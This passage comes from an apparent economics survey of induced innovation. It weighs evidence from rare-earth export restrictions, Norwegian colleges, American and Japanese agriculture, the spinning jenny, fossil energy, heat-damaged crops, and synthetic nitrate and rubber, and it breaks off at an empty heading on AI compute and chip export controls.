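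Outside China, industries with one standard deviation more exposure produced 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010. The estimate for China, where rare earths remained plentiful, was close to zero but very imprecise. One Korean company patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and gave the recent price rise as its reason. The surge in patents on rare-earth technologies ended after 2015, which suggests that the general growth of electric cars and wind power did not cause it.

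Some of these patents cover ways to use less rare earth, and others cover ways to use none. Alfaro and her co-authors count both as making rare earths more productive. When companies discussed innovation in calls with investors, they talked mostly about reducing or replacing rare earths. Some inventors thus responded to scarcity by making a substitute work, as others had with cotton, so the contrast between the two cases is less sharp than the theory suggests.

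The estimates of σ between rare earths and labour range from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles, and are below 1 in eight of the 12 manufacturing industries. But Alfaro and colleagues had no data on what industries in different countries spent on rare earths, so they assumed that the theory was right and inferred σ from how patenting responded to prices. The low values are therefore not independent evidence that complementarity steers invention towards a scarce input. The estimates of σ for cotton do not depend on patents.

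### Exports and the cost of the restrictions

After 2010, exports from more exposed industries outside China also grew faster than exports from less exposed industries in the same country, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. The effect was clearest in Japan and Europe, and the estimate for the United States was small and uncertain.

This is surprising, because technology that only augments a scarce input should not fully make up for its loss. Alfaro and her co-authors explain it with the additional assumption that each new invention makes other inventions for the same input less productive, perhaps because they compete for the same researchers. In their model, this strengthens the incentive to invent when inputs are complements. They set the strength of this effect to match the patent data, so the model shows that their explanation is possible but doesn't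 test it separately.

They also estimated the cost of the restrictions by using the model to simulate a Chinese export tax that made rare earths three times as expensive abroad as in China.

| Change in GDP | With induced innovation | With fixed technology |
|---|---|---|
| Countries outside China | −0.013% to −0.029% | −0.041% to −0.076% |
| China | +0.056% | about +0.15% |

Induced innovation removed roughly two-thirds of other countries' losses and a similar share of China's gain. Other countries still lost, so the faster export growth does not mean the restrictions made them richer. In the model, industries that relied on rare earths did better than others, and some innovation shifted towards them.

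China has since imposed wider controls. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in late 2024, and in April 2025 it restricted six rare earths and the magnets made from them. By October 2025, its controls covered exports to every country and some products made abroad, according to the think tank IFP (2025). It is too early for a study like the one of the 2010 restrictions, because patent offices often take years to grant a patent. Alfaro and her co-authors simulated their export tax with twice the supply of rare earths, roughly the 2025 level, and found only slightly larger effects.

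### The pay of skilled workers

The best-known claim of strong bias is Acemoglu's 1998 explanation of why American graduates' wage advantage grew in the 1980s while their numbers were still rising. He later used the same theory to explain why new technologies around 1800 favoured unskilled workers.

The model can explain the American case only if state dependence is fairly strong. A standard estimate by Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy puts σ between graduates and other workers at 1.4. At that value, the model produces strong bias only if δ is above 0.6. If δ is above about 0.71, the model no longer settles into a balance between the two technologies. If δ is below 0.6, the rise in graduates' relative pay must have some other cause, such as computers that inventors would have developed anyway.

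The timing is not conclusive, because young people may also have gone to college because they expected graduates to earn more. Paul Beaudry and David Green proposed another explanation, in which firms switch to an existing technology because skilled workers are abundant. This could produce much the same wages and worker numbers, but firms would be adopting a technology rather than inventing one.

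Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2018), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, found a better test in Norway, where 15 municipalities gained a college between 1967 and 1981. These colleges taught two- and three-year courses and did almost no research, so they affected local firms mainly by supplying graduates. The researchers compared each municipality with a weighted average of others in the same part of the country whose wages or workforce had followed a similar path before the college opened.

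Ten years after a college opened, the share of workers under 35 with a college education was nearly 4 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. The relative earnings of skilled workers over 35 rose soon after the opening. Younger skilled workers had to compete with the new graduates, and their relative earnings did not change at first but rose later. For a given supply of skilled workers, the college raised their relative earnings by an extra 1.5 per cent a year.

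Local firms also spent more on research and employed more people to do it. Carneiro and colleagues found, using data on factory output but not wages, that skilled workers had become more productive too. Earnings rose only around the nine colleges that taught science or technical subjects, which suggests that the graduates' skills mattered more than the students' spending in local shops.

The colleges were not placed at random, however. The government wanted them to help stagnating regions, and local industry may have influenced which colleges taught technical subjects. To separate the effects of supply and technology, the study assumes that firms did not change their technology in the first two years. Assuming three or four years instead gave similar results.

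The estimated σ of 1.07 fits poorly with the model in which inventors augment one input or the other, because δ would have to lie between 0.930 and 0.935 to produce strong bias and still leave a balance between the two technologies. The Norwegian results fit better with the model that Carneiro and his co-authors use, in which firms switch to a different technology once there are enough skilled workers. A Norwegian municipality is also a tiny market for a machine maker, so much of the change probably came from adopting technology developed elsewhere. The study is good evidence that a larger supply of skilled workers can raise demand for them, but weaker evidence that it leads to new inventions.

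### Single episodes and longer records

A war or an export ban can show that a change in supply caused a change in invention, because inventors did not start it. But each episode is only one event. Hanlon tried all 1,540 ways of choosing three technologies from his 22, and almost none gave an increase as large as the one for gins, openers and carding machines, so chance differences between machines are an unlikely explanation. But the result would look the same if the war had affected those three kinds of machine for some reason other than Indian cotton.

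Economists also tend to study shortages that inventors visibly responded to. Historians had written about the new cotton machinery long before Hanlon counted the patents, and a shortage that inventors ignored would have attracted less attention. These episodes can show that scarcity sometimes redirects invention, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

How inventors respond to a shortage also depends on how long they expect it to last. In August 1862, *The Economist* predicted that American cotton would be scarcer "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". Inventors might have done much less if they had expected a short war.

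Longer records from many countries avoid some of these problems, and they support the opposite conclusion. Blum (2010), in *Endowments, Output, and the Bias of Directed Innovation*, studied manufacturing in 27 countries from 1973 to 1990. When a country gained capital, skilled labour or unskilled labour, every industry used more of that input, and the return on it fell. The country's mix of industries did not change, even after 15 years.

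The fall in an input's return was more than 50 per cent larger in the long run than in the short run, so an initial fall of 10 per cent would eventually grow to more than 15 per cent. Weak bias predicts a smaller fall in the long run. Blum concluded that most induced innovation had favoured the scarce input.

Countries can buy machines designed for the world market, which could explain why weak bias did not appear, but not why returns kept falling. Other changes over those years, such as new trade policies or further growth in the supply of the input, might have lowered returns. These are harder to rule out across 27 countries than in a single episode. Blum's result therefore casts doubt on whether weak bias is common, but it does not refute the evidence from cotton and Norway.

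## Agriculture and early industrialisation: the contested evidence

Economists first tested induced innovation on farming, which has long records of prices, land, labour and fertiliser. In *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development*, Hayami and Ruttan (1971) developed their 1970 comparison of the United States, which had plenty of land but few workers, with Japan, which had many workers but little land. In 1880, a hectare of arable land cost an American farm worker 181 days' wages and a Japanese farm worker 1,874 (Yamada and Ruttan, 1980, *International Comparisons of Productivity in Agriculture*).

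If scarcity of an input leads to inventions that save it, Americans should have looked for ways to let each worker farm more land, and the Japanese for ways to grow more on each hectare. Hayami and Ruttan's figures fit this prediction.

| | US, 1880 | US, 1960 | Japan, 1880 | Japan, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arable land per male worker (hectares) | 10 | 46 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Animal and tractor power per male worker (horsepower) | 1.8 | 40.9 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
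| Fertiliser per hectare (kg) | 1.5 | 41.6 | 13 | 260 |
| Output per male worker (1880 = 100) | 100 | 680 | 100 | 453 |
| Output per hectare (1880 = 100) | 100 | 143 | 100 | 280 |

American farmers adopted reapers, combines and tractors, while Japanese farmers adopted rice varieties that responded well to fertiliser. In 1940, American output per hectare was still 6 per cent below its 1880 level, but Japan's had doubled.

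Hayami and Ruttan also compared input ratios with prices at five-year intervals. In the United States, the prices of land and machinery relative to wages accounted for over 80 per cent of the variation in land per worker and in power per worker. The price of fertiliser relative to land accounted for almost 90 per cent of the variation in fertiliser per hectare, and this relationship was very similar in Japan. But prices explained land and power per worker poorly in Japan. Hayami and Ruttan suggested that these ratios had changed too little there to show a clear relationship, and that some Japanese equipment, such as horse ploughs that dug deeper, was meant to raise yields.

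These correlations concern the inputs farmers used, so they could reflect substitution or adoption rather than invention. Hayami and Ruttan argued that the changes were far too large for farmers to have made with fixed technology. Evidence from rice in South-East Asia supports this. In the 1960s, fertiliser was much cheaper there relative to rice than it had been in Japan around 1900, yet yields stayed low because the local varieties gained little from it. More responsive varieties arrived only in the late 1960s, after years of research. Cheap fertiliser was therefore not enough to produce the invention. In Hayami and Ruttan's account, farmers also have to press public research stations for help, and the stations have to reward scientists who provide it.

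### American prices and regions

A difference between two countries does not show that inventors responded to price changes within either of them. Olmstead and Rhode (1993), in *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture*, looked for such a response in American states and regions between 1880 and 1980 and found no support for the hypothesis.

Olmstead and Rhode also disputed the usual account that nineteenth-century Americans mechanised because land was becoming cheaper relative to labour. In *Creating Abundance*, they report that the price of land roughly tripled relative to farm wages between 1850 and 1910. The table gives some of their later figures, with each ratio set to 100 in 1910.

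| Year | Land price relative to wages | Wages relative to machinery prices | Land price relative to fertiliser prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 64 | 54 | 24 |
| 1910 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1940 | 58 | 104 | 79 |
| 1970 | 56 | 210 | 583 |

Until 1910, these prices gave inventors a growing reason to save land. Between 1910 and 1940, land became cheaper relative to both wages and fertiliser, yet in the 1930s plant breeders introduced hybrid maize and yields began to rise. Hayami and Ruttan had attributed the new crops to the falling price of fertiliser, but most of that fall came after 1940.

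The second column fits the hypothesis better. Wages nearly doubled relative to machinery prices between 1880 and 1910, so farmers had a growing reason to choose machines over hired hands, even though land was also becoming more expensive. Olmstead and Rhode also concede that rents measure the scarcity of land better than purchase prices do. Rents rose much more slowly, and using them improves the model's performance. American land also remained far cheaper relative to labour than Japanese land throughout, which matters if inventors respond to the level of prices as well as to changes in them.

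The regional pattern is harder to explain. In the main wheat-growing regions of the United States, land per worker rose by 115 per cent between 1880 and 1930. In the rest of the country it rose by 11 per cent, less than in Japan, and in the highly mechanised Pacific states it fell. Hayami and Ruttan's history of American farm inventions was mostly about harvesting wheat.

Olmstead and Rhode also argue that economists had overlooked most of the innovation on American farms. Farmers were moving onto colder and drier land and fighting new pests and diseases, and yields would have fallen without new varieties. Wendelin Grimm, a Minnesota farmer, spent forty years adapting alfalfa to northern winters. Because yields stayed flat, they suggested that nobody was improving crops. Few such improvements appear in patent records either, because inventors rarely patented plants or animals in the nineteenth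 century.

New crop varieties could save labour as well as land. One new type of cotton let workers pick four times as much. Hardy alfalfa and wheat made cheap northern land more useful, so they favoured the abundant input, as weak equilibrium bias predicts. The record of biological innovation is therefore strong evidence against the claim that Americans only tried to save labour, but weaker evidence against induced innovation in general.

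### Statistical tests on American farms

One problem with Hayami and Ruttan's results is that two series that both rise for decades will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Later economists therefore tested for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between series that each drift over time. Machado (1995), in *Testing the induced innovation hypothesis using cointegration analysis*, found little support in American farm data from 1948 to 1983. Thirtle, Schimmelpfennig and Townsend (2002), in *Induced Innovation in United States Agriculture, 1880–1990*, used a much longer period and allowed for a break in 1920. They found a stable relationship, and also that changes in prices and research spending came before changes in which inputs technology saved.

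Qinghua Liu and Richard Shumway found little support for induced innovation in state-level data in 2006. Yucan Liu and Shumway reached the same conclusion in 2009 using three different methods, but pointed out that the hypothesis could be true and still fail all three tests. As in Binswanger's model, the direction of research depends on the cost of the research as well as on input prices. If the inputs that become expensive are also the hardest to save, research may focus on saving other inputs.

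*Non-Neutral Marginal Innovation Costs, Omitted Variables, and Induced Innovation* (2020) puts this defence into a CES model with a fixed research budget. Let p₁ and p₂ be the expected prices of two inputs, and c₁ and c₂ the research costs of augmenting each by one per cent. The best ratio of the productivity terms is then:

A₁ / A₂ ∝ (p₁ / p₂)^((1 − σ)/(1 + θ − σ)) · (c₁ / c₂)^(−θ/(1 + θ − σ))

The parameter θ, which is above 1, measures how quickly the trade-off between the two kinds of research worsens. If σ is 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a doubling of the first input's relative price leads inventors to augment it 19 per cent more relative to the other. But a rise of only 26 per cent in the relative cost of that research cancels the effect, so a test that leaves out research costs could easily miss a real response to prices.

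Nobody has good data on these costs, so the study compares changes across 48 states between 1960 and 2004. This removes cost differences between states that stay constant over time, and cost changes that are the same in every state. In 27 of 48 estimates, farmers used significantly less of an input if its expected price had been higher a few years earlier. Support for induced innovation was strongest for capital, labour and purchased materials such as fertiliser and fuel, and weakest for land.

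This evidence is moderate support at best. The study measures input use, so slow adoption of existing methods could produce the same result. It also assumes a lag of at most five years, though farm research can take much longer to affect production. The defence can also explain away too much, since almost any negative result fits some pattern of research costs that nobody has measured.

In 2015, economists at Washington State University avoided part of the problem by testing where public research money went, an approach close to the one Lau and Yotopoulos had recommended. They tested whether states where an input was relatively expensive spent relatively more on research to save it. *Non-Neutral Marginal Innovation Costs, Omitted Variables, and Induced Innovation* reports that their first set of tests supported the hypothesis in 59 per cent of cases. A second set with fewer assumptions supported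 it in only 60 of 390 estimates. Chance alone would have produced about 20, but the estimates overlapped heavily, so the excess is weaker evidence than it looks.

In the second set, the hypothesis held up best for fertiliser and energy and worst for land. Land is a poor test case because fertile land is expensive for what it produces, so a high price may result from good technology as well as prompt it. The same problem affects the comparison between Japan and the United States.

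### Scarce labour and American machinery

The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that scarce labour explained why American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones. American workers were more expensive, and firms could not easily hire more of them at the going wage. Acemoglu quotes his conclusion that the American entrepreneur had "a greater inducement than his British counterpart to replace labour by machines".

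The second half of Habakkuk's argument, about how hard it was to hire, resembles Fellner's reply to Salter. In 1966 Peter Temin raised a difficulty with the first half, about high wages. Interest rates were also higher in America, so machines cost more to finance, and high wages favour machinery only if they are high relative to the cost of owning it. Habakkuk's comparison also doesn't separate adopting machines from inventing them.

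### The spinning jenny

Robert Allen similarly argues that inventors in Britain's Industrial Revolution developed machines that replaced workers with capital and fuel because wages were high and coal was cheap. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, for example, burned so much coal that it was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Britain's many coal mines made the engine worth developing in Britain. Engineers later reduced its coal use, and many of Britain's most efficient engines worked in Cornwall, where coal was expensive.

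Allen's best-known calculation is about the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in Lancashire in the 1760s. The jenny let one person spin many threads at once. Allen assumed that a hand spinner worked the equivalent of 100 full days a year and that a jenny would let her make the same amount of yarn in a third of the time. He also assumed that the machine lasted ten years and that yearly repairs cost a tenth of its price.

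| In days of a spinner's wages | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 134 | 311 |
| Labour saved each year | 67 | 67 |
| Repairs each year | 13 | 31 |
| Net saving each year | 53 | 36 |
| Yearly rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

In India, where wages were lower still, the return on a jenny was negative. By about 1790, Britain had some 20,000 jennies and France about 900. Allen concluded that developing the jenny was worth the time and money in Britain but not in France. Acemoglu mentions Mark Elvin's similar argument that spinners in fourteenth-century China had an advanced wheel for hemp but later abandoned it and never used it for cotton, largely because labour was cheap.

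The result depends heavily on the assumption that a household with a jenny makes no more yarn than before. Ugo Gragnolati, Daniele Moschella and Emanuele Pugliese objected in 2011 that such a household could keep working the same hours and sell more yarn. If it worked all 100 days and sold the extra yarn at the old price, the jenny would save 200 days of hand spinning a year, and the French return would be about 54 per cent. The return would be lower if the extra yarn reduced the price, but the jenny might well have been profitable in France.

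McCloskey, in *An Open Letter to Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode*, repeats Salter's objection that "a dollar saved is a dollar saved" and accuses Allen of confusing innovation with the choice between known methods. Allen's calculation is about buying a jenny, but inventors have costs to recover, and they have little reason to spend years developing a machine that few people would buy. McCloskey's criticism applies more strongly to the French and British figures for jennies in use, since these measure only adoption.

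### Spinners' wages and mechanics' skills

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider challenged the wage evidence in 2019, using records of what British women and children earned from hand spinning between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Most earned very little, and their wages did not rise substantially before the spinning jenny appeared. Allen disputed this reading of the records in 2020.

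Allen's result depends heavily on his assumption that English spinners earned 6.25 pence a day. If they earned 4 pence, the price of a jenny would rise from 134 to 210 days' wages, and the return would fall from 38 to about 17 per cent. That is still well above the French return, so lower wages would weaken Allen's explanation but not reverse the comparison. The lack of any clear rise in wages before the 1760s is a bigger problem for theories in which a change in price prompts invention.

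Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda dispute that high wages made British labour expensive. In a 2014 article they argued that British workers earned more than French ones because they were better fed, stronger and more skilled, and so produced more. An employer who pays twice the wage for twice the output has no extra reason to buy a machine. They attribute Britain's lead to its many skilled craftsmen, such as millwrights and clockmakers, who could build, repair and improve new machines.

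"The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution" (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared English counties and found that industry grew fastest where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful. Being near coal made little difference. These findings are a difficulty for Robert Allen's argument that high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines in Britain. But a machine invented in low-wage Lancashire could be sold all over Britain, including where wages were high, so the county results are better evidence of where factories grew than of why inventors built the machines. Both explanations can also be true, since high wages may make a machine worth inventing and skilled mechanics may make it possible.

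### Bottlenecks

Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian of technology, proposed in 1969 that inventors respond mostly to bottlenecks in production rather than to relative prices. He agreed with Salter that firms want to cut any cost, so an engineer cannot tell from high wages alone which problem to solve. But when one part of a process holds back the rest, everyone involved can see where an improvement would help.

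Textiles are the classic example of a bottleneck drawing inventors' attention. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let a weaver make cloth much faster, but each weaver already depended on several spinners, who could not keep up, so inventors turned to spinning. Once the new spinning machines produced plenty of yarn, weaving became the slow step, and inventors worked on power looms. Around 1900, new steels let cutting tools run much faster than the machines holding them could bear, so manufacturers redesigned the machines. Rosenberg thought strikes and interrupted supplies could focus attention in the same way. Richard Roberts, for example, developed his self-acting spinning mule after employers asked him for a way to break the power of striking spinners.

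In a CES model, the slow step in production is the scarce input when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, and augmenting it raises output most. If firms bought each step on a market, the slow step's price would also rise, and Hicks and Rosenberg would make the same prediction. But most steps inside a factory have no market price, and an engineer can find the slow one by seeing where unfinished work piles up. Hayami and Ruttan used Rosenberg's idea to explain how public scientists could respond to scarcity without following prices.

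A bottleneck only directs attention to a problem, which may be too hard to solve. Thirtle and Ruttan cite Rosenberg's later argument that science and technology develop partly by their own logic, which makes some inventions much more expensive than others regardless of demand. This argument is similar to the defence of the farm tests.

Historians can find a bottleneck behind almost any successful invention once they know what it improved, so testing the theory requires evidence of scarcity from before the invention. For the spinning jenny, that evidence is mixed. Weavers complained of waiting for yarn, but Humphries and Schneider found no large rise in spinners' pay, which merchants should have bid up if yarn was so scarce.

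## How far induced innovation has relieved shortages

Inventors can respond to a shortage without relieving it much. One way to measure the relief is to track the scarce input's share of total cost. If the input is hard to replace and technology does not respond, this share climbs towards 100 per cent as the input becomes scarcer. If inventors make each unit go further, about as fast as the input becomes scarcer, the share levels off. This is erosion of the shortage, because people still need the input. If inventors find a substitute, the share can shrink towards zero, which is removal.

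### Fossil energy in the American economy

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, studied coal, oil and gas in the United States from 1949. Fossil energy's share of output began at about 3 per cent, rose steeply after the oil shock of 1973 and fell between 1981 and the late 1990s. From year to year, the share moved almost exactly with the price of fossil energy, because firms kept using nearly the same amount whatever it cost. The study's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, between energy and a combination of capital and labour are 0.05 and 0.005, which means that in the short run the economy needs the two in almost fixed proportions.

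They then inferred energy's productivity term, A_E, from output (Y), fossil energy use (E) and energy's cost share (s_E), with γ as energy's weight in the CES function:

A_E = (Y/E) · (s_E/γ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Energy-saving technology (A_E) grew by 0.1 per cent a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54 per cent a year from 1973 to 2009. The productivity of capital and labour grew more slowly from about 1970 until the mid-1980s, as one would expect if the supply of researchers was limited and some had switched to work on saving energy.

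When σ is close to zero, A_E is almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy, so it reflects much more than invention. It also rises when firms install existing equipment that is more efficient, when power companies replace coal with nuclear energy, or when people spend more on services. Growth in services cannot explain the whole change, because manufacturing shows a similar, though weaker, break in the 1970s. But Popp credited induced innovation with only about a third of the response of energy use to prices.

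Some of the improvement may also have been autonomous. Shanker and Stern (2018), in *Energy intensity, growth and technical change*, report that energy use per unit of output fell by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent a year over the past century, in the United States and worldwide. It kept falling when energy prices were flat or declining, so they attribute much of the fall to causes other than price. A_E barely changed before 1973, which fits induced innovation better, but this evidence comes from a single break in one country's data.

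### A long-run share of about 7 per cent

Hassler and his co-authors assume in their projection that fossil fuel is finite and that its use must eventually fall by about 1.5 per cent a year. If each kind of technical progress continued at a fixed pace, energy's share of costs would be stable only by coincidence. By their formula, even energy-saving progress of 2.54 per cent a year, the rate achieved after 1973, would be too slow to keep that share from approaching 100 per cent.

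In their main model, researchers can switch between saving energy and making capital and labour more productive. When energy's share of costs rises, more of them work on saving energy, until the share stops rising. The final share follows Kennedy's rule. On the estimated frontier, giving up 0.1 percentage points of yearly progress on capital and labour yields about 1.4 points of progress on energy. This is worthwhile as long as the cost share of capital and labour is less than 13.7 times that of energy. Energy's share therefore settles at 1/14.7, or 6.8 per cent, while consumption grows by 1.94 per cent a year.

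The trade-off is much less certain than the low σ. When Hassler and colleagues estimated it from slower movements in the two productivity terms, the long-run share was about 14 per cent. Their main estimate also depends on how productive energy research is, and the data barely narrowed the range they had assumed for that. Across that range, their equations give a share of roughly 6 to 10 per cent.

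In the version published in 2021, Hassler and colleagues call the long-run share "modest" and still find that consumption can keep growing. Their companion paper, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), reuses the published parameter values, which imply a share of about 7 per cent and consumption growth of about 1.9 per cent. The 2019 result therefore seems to have survived.

A stable share also depends on the model's strong assumption that a given number of researchers always raises energy's productivity by the same percentage, however far it has already risen. In Acemoglu's terms, this means state dependence, δ, is exactly 1. With no state dependence and σ near zero, the effective elasticity, 1/(2 − σ), would be only about one half, and energy's share would keep climbing.

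The table shows how much this matters, starting from a share of 7 per cent and assuming that energy becomes scarcer relative to capital and labour by 2.1 per cent a year, the long-run pace in the model. The shares come from Acemoglu's long-run formula with σ close to zero, which leaves out the time inventors need to adjust.

| Technology | Energy's cost share after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Fixed | nearly 100% |
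| Induced, δ = 0 | 38% |
| Induced, δ = 0.5 | 18% |
| Induced, δ = 0.9 | 8.5% |
| Induced, δ = 1 | 7% |

Induced innovation relieves most of the shortage over a century even when δ is 0.5.

### Energy taxes and rebound

An input's cost share can stay stable while people use more of the input. *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey 2018) models an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is 0 in the short run and 1 in the long run. In the model, fuel never runs out but becomes more expensive to extract. Energy's cost share is stable in the long run, yet without new policies the economy uses more energy every year.

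Casey also calculated why the American economy became less polluting. Between 1971 and 2014, carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output fell by more than 60 per cent. The electricity, petrol and other energy that final users needed per unit of output fell by almost exactly as much. Emissions per unit of raw energy fell by only about 15 per cent, and greater losses in turning raw energy into electricity and fuel roughly cancelled that gain. Lower energy use per unit of output therefore did far more to reduce emissions than cleaner energy did, though final users' energy needs also fall when an economy shifts towards services.

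Economists who study climate policy often use a Cobb–Douglas function instead, in which σ is always 1, because they reason that induced innovation makes it 1 in the long run anyway. Casey tested this by finding the energy taxes that would cut American energy use by 40 per cent between 2005 and 2055 in a Cobb–Douglas model, then applying the same taxes in his own. Energy use missed the target by 15 percentage points, and the taxes cost consumers twice as much. Over a century, total energy use was 24 per cent higher than in the Cobb–Douglas model, or 22 per cent higher in Casey's 2019 version. Firms in a Cobb–Douglas model cut their energy use as soon as the tax takes effect, whereas in Casey's they have to wait for better machines. The delay matters because warming depends on the carbon dioxide that has built up in the atmosphere.

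Using an input more efficiently can also raise demand for it, an effect called rebound. When cars need less petrol per kilometre, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more. In a CES model where energy is a small part of cost, and with output and the price of energy unchanged, a one per cent rise in energy's productivity changes energy use by σ − 1 per cent. At σ = 0.05, rebound cancels a twentieth of the saving, and at σ = 0.5 it cancels half. At σ = 1 nothing is saved, and above 1 energy use rises, which economists call backfire. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Cheaper production also makes people richer, which raises energy use further. Estimates of economy-wide rebound vary widely, but some are close to 100 per cent.

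Casey's model adds a rebound that works through invention. A sudden improvement in efficiency lowers energy use at first, but it also reduces the reward for saving more energy. Inventors turn to other work, and later machines are less efficient than they would have been. Energy use then rises above what it would have been without the improvement. In the 2018 version, this later excess cancels the early saving, while in the version published in 2024, the improvement raises energy use in the long run. A lasting subsidy for efficiency research reduces long-run energy use because it changes what inventors gain from such research in every later year.

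Rebound, the increase in energy use that follows an efficiency gain, defeats a policy meant to reduce pollution, but it is not a loss to people who are short of energy. They use more because each unit now does more for them.

### Heat and American crops

Good growing weather is an input to farming too, and climate change is making it scarcer. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, measured how much exposure to extreme heat increased for 69 American crops between the 1950s and the 2010s. They counted only heat above the temperature that each crop tolerates, such as 33°C for soybeans and 36°C for cotton. They measured it where farmers grew each crop in 1959, so that later moves to cooler land would not affect the results.

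Breeders released more new varieties of the crops that had become more exposed to heat. For the average crop, this change led to about 20 per cent more varieties. Patents that mentioned heat, drought or climate change also increased, while other patents for the same crops did not.

Estimating how much this helped farmers was harder. Moscona and Sastry reasoned that a county has more heat-resistant varieties to choose from if its crops have suffered from heat elsewhere in the country. They found that extra heat reduced farmland values much less in such counties. From this they calculated that innovation had offset 19.9 per cent of the heat damage to American farmland values since 1960 (95 per cent confidence interval 15.3 to 24.5). They projected that it could offset 13 per cent of the damage by 2100.

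Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Problems with Poor Proxies*, objects that this measure of innovation really measures heat. Counties that grow crops damaged by heat elsewhere are nearly always hot themselves, so the calculation in effect compares very hot counties with moderately hot ones. Further heat does less damage where crops are already failing, whether or not farmers have better seeds. When he used counts of new varieties and patents instead, the protective effect shrank by at least 99.8 per cent and was indistinguishable from zero.

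The new varieties may still have helped. Many of the varieties in his counts had nothing to do with heat, and breeders may have worked hardest on the crops suffering most, which could hide a benefit. But the 20 per cent figure no longer has reliable support, and even if it were right, farmers would have borne four-fifths of the damage.

The American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, when wind stripped soil from much of the Plains, produced a similar response. Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, found a strong and lasting shift in invention towards the crops most exposed to erosion. He concludes that this shift reduced farmers' losses.

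### Replacing nitrate and rubber

In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world's wheat harvest would come to depend on nitrate fertiliser from Chile, and that the deposits would run out within decades. He urged chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to turn that nitrogen into ammonia, and the German company BASF opened a factory using his method in 1913. By the 1930s, factories supplied far more nitrogen than Chile's mines.

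Chile was still exporting plenty of nitrate when Haber did this work, so he was responding at most to an expected shortage. After the invention, a blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from Chile and led to much larger factories. Haber also depended on recent science. Chemists had learned only in the late nineteenth century to calculate how temperature and pressure affect a reaction like this one, so a nitrate shortage in 1850 could hardly have led to the same process. The French chemist Henry Le Chatelier, who had helped to develop the theory behind these calculations, tried to make ammonia in 1901 and gave up after an explosion.

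Synthetic rubber followed a similar course. Early in 1942, Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about nine-tenths of America's natural rubber. The United States had made very little synthetic rubber before, but by 1944 it was making more than 700,000 tons a year. Most of this was a type that German chemists had invented in 1929, so the wartime shortage led mainly to adoption and better manufacturing. Scarcity may have mattered more earlier, because German companies had begun looking for synthetic rubber before the First World War, when natural rubber was expensive. Synthetic rubber has only partly replaced natural rubber, which still makes up more than two-fifths of the rubber the world uses, partly because aircraft and lorry tyres need it.

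Replacing one input can create dependence on another. Most ammonia factories now run on natural gas, and many European ones cut production when gas prices jumped in 2022. Similarly, in one version of Hassler and colleagues' model, renewable energy gradually replaces oil. Oil's share of the energy supply shrinks towards zero, but energy as a whole takes about the same share of income as when oil is the only source.

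People can also relieve a shortage by finding more of the input or extracting it more cheaply. Adjusted for inflation, the prices of oil, lead, zinc and copper show no clear upward trend over the past century or more. This is good evidence that these materials have not become much scarcer, but it doesn't show that inventors found ways to use less of them.

### Diminishing returns and physical floors

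Innovation has to keep reducing the need for an input for as long as the input keeps getting scarcer. In the 2019 projection, energy's productivity grows by 3.5 per cent a year indefinitely, faster than it did after the oil shocks. After a century, one unit of fossil energy would have to do the work that 31 units do today.

Many processes cannot improve that much. The first ammonia factories used roughly 100 gigajoules of energy per tonne, while the best modern ones use about 28. The chemistry requires at least about 21, so inventors have already made most of the possible savings and can cut the best factories' use by at most another quarter. Further savings also tend to cost more as a process approaches its minimum.

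If every process used as little energy as possible, energy's share of costs would start to rise again. People could delay this by spending more on things that need little energy. But if those things are poor substitutes for food, heating and transport, the activities that need energy would take a growing share of spending.

Replacing fossil fuel with solar energy would make the task easier, though energy's productivity would still have to grow. Sunlight arrives at a steady rate and does not run out, so in the long run that productivity would only have to grow as fast as output, at about 2 per cent a year.

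### How long relief takes

| Shortage | First response | Later relief |
|---|---|---|
| American cotton, 1861 | Patents for the key machines surged during the war | Mills wasted 19 to 30 per cent less Indian cotton by 1866–1868 |
| Chilean nitrate, warning in 1898 | Laboratory process in 1909 | First factory in 1913 |
| Natural rubber, 1942 | Main type of synthetic rubber already existed | Mass production within about two years |
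| Mexican farm workers, 1965 | Patents rose almost at once | Farmland had not regained its relative value by 1982 |
| Oil, 1973 | Half of the eventual rise in patents within four years | Much of the saving came after prices had fallen again |
| Cool growing weather, from 1960 | New varieties mostly within the same decade | Disputed |

Shortages eased fastest where a working method already existed. The rubber programme needed factories but hardly any new chemistry, and engineers could alter a carding machine for Indian cotton in weeks. Shortages took much longer to ease where the new technology had to replace expensive equipment, as with oil.

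How early inventors start also matters. Countries that expected their workforces to age installed more robots in advance, and Haber's work on ammonia came before the blockade. But Moscona and Sastry found no sign that plant breeders prepared for future heat. Crops whose exposure to heat rose after 1980 had received no extra new varieties before then.

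## Compute-saving methods at AI labs and the effect of chip export controls

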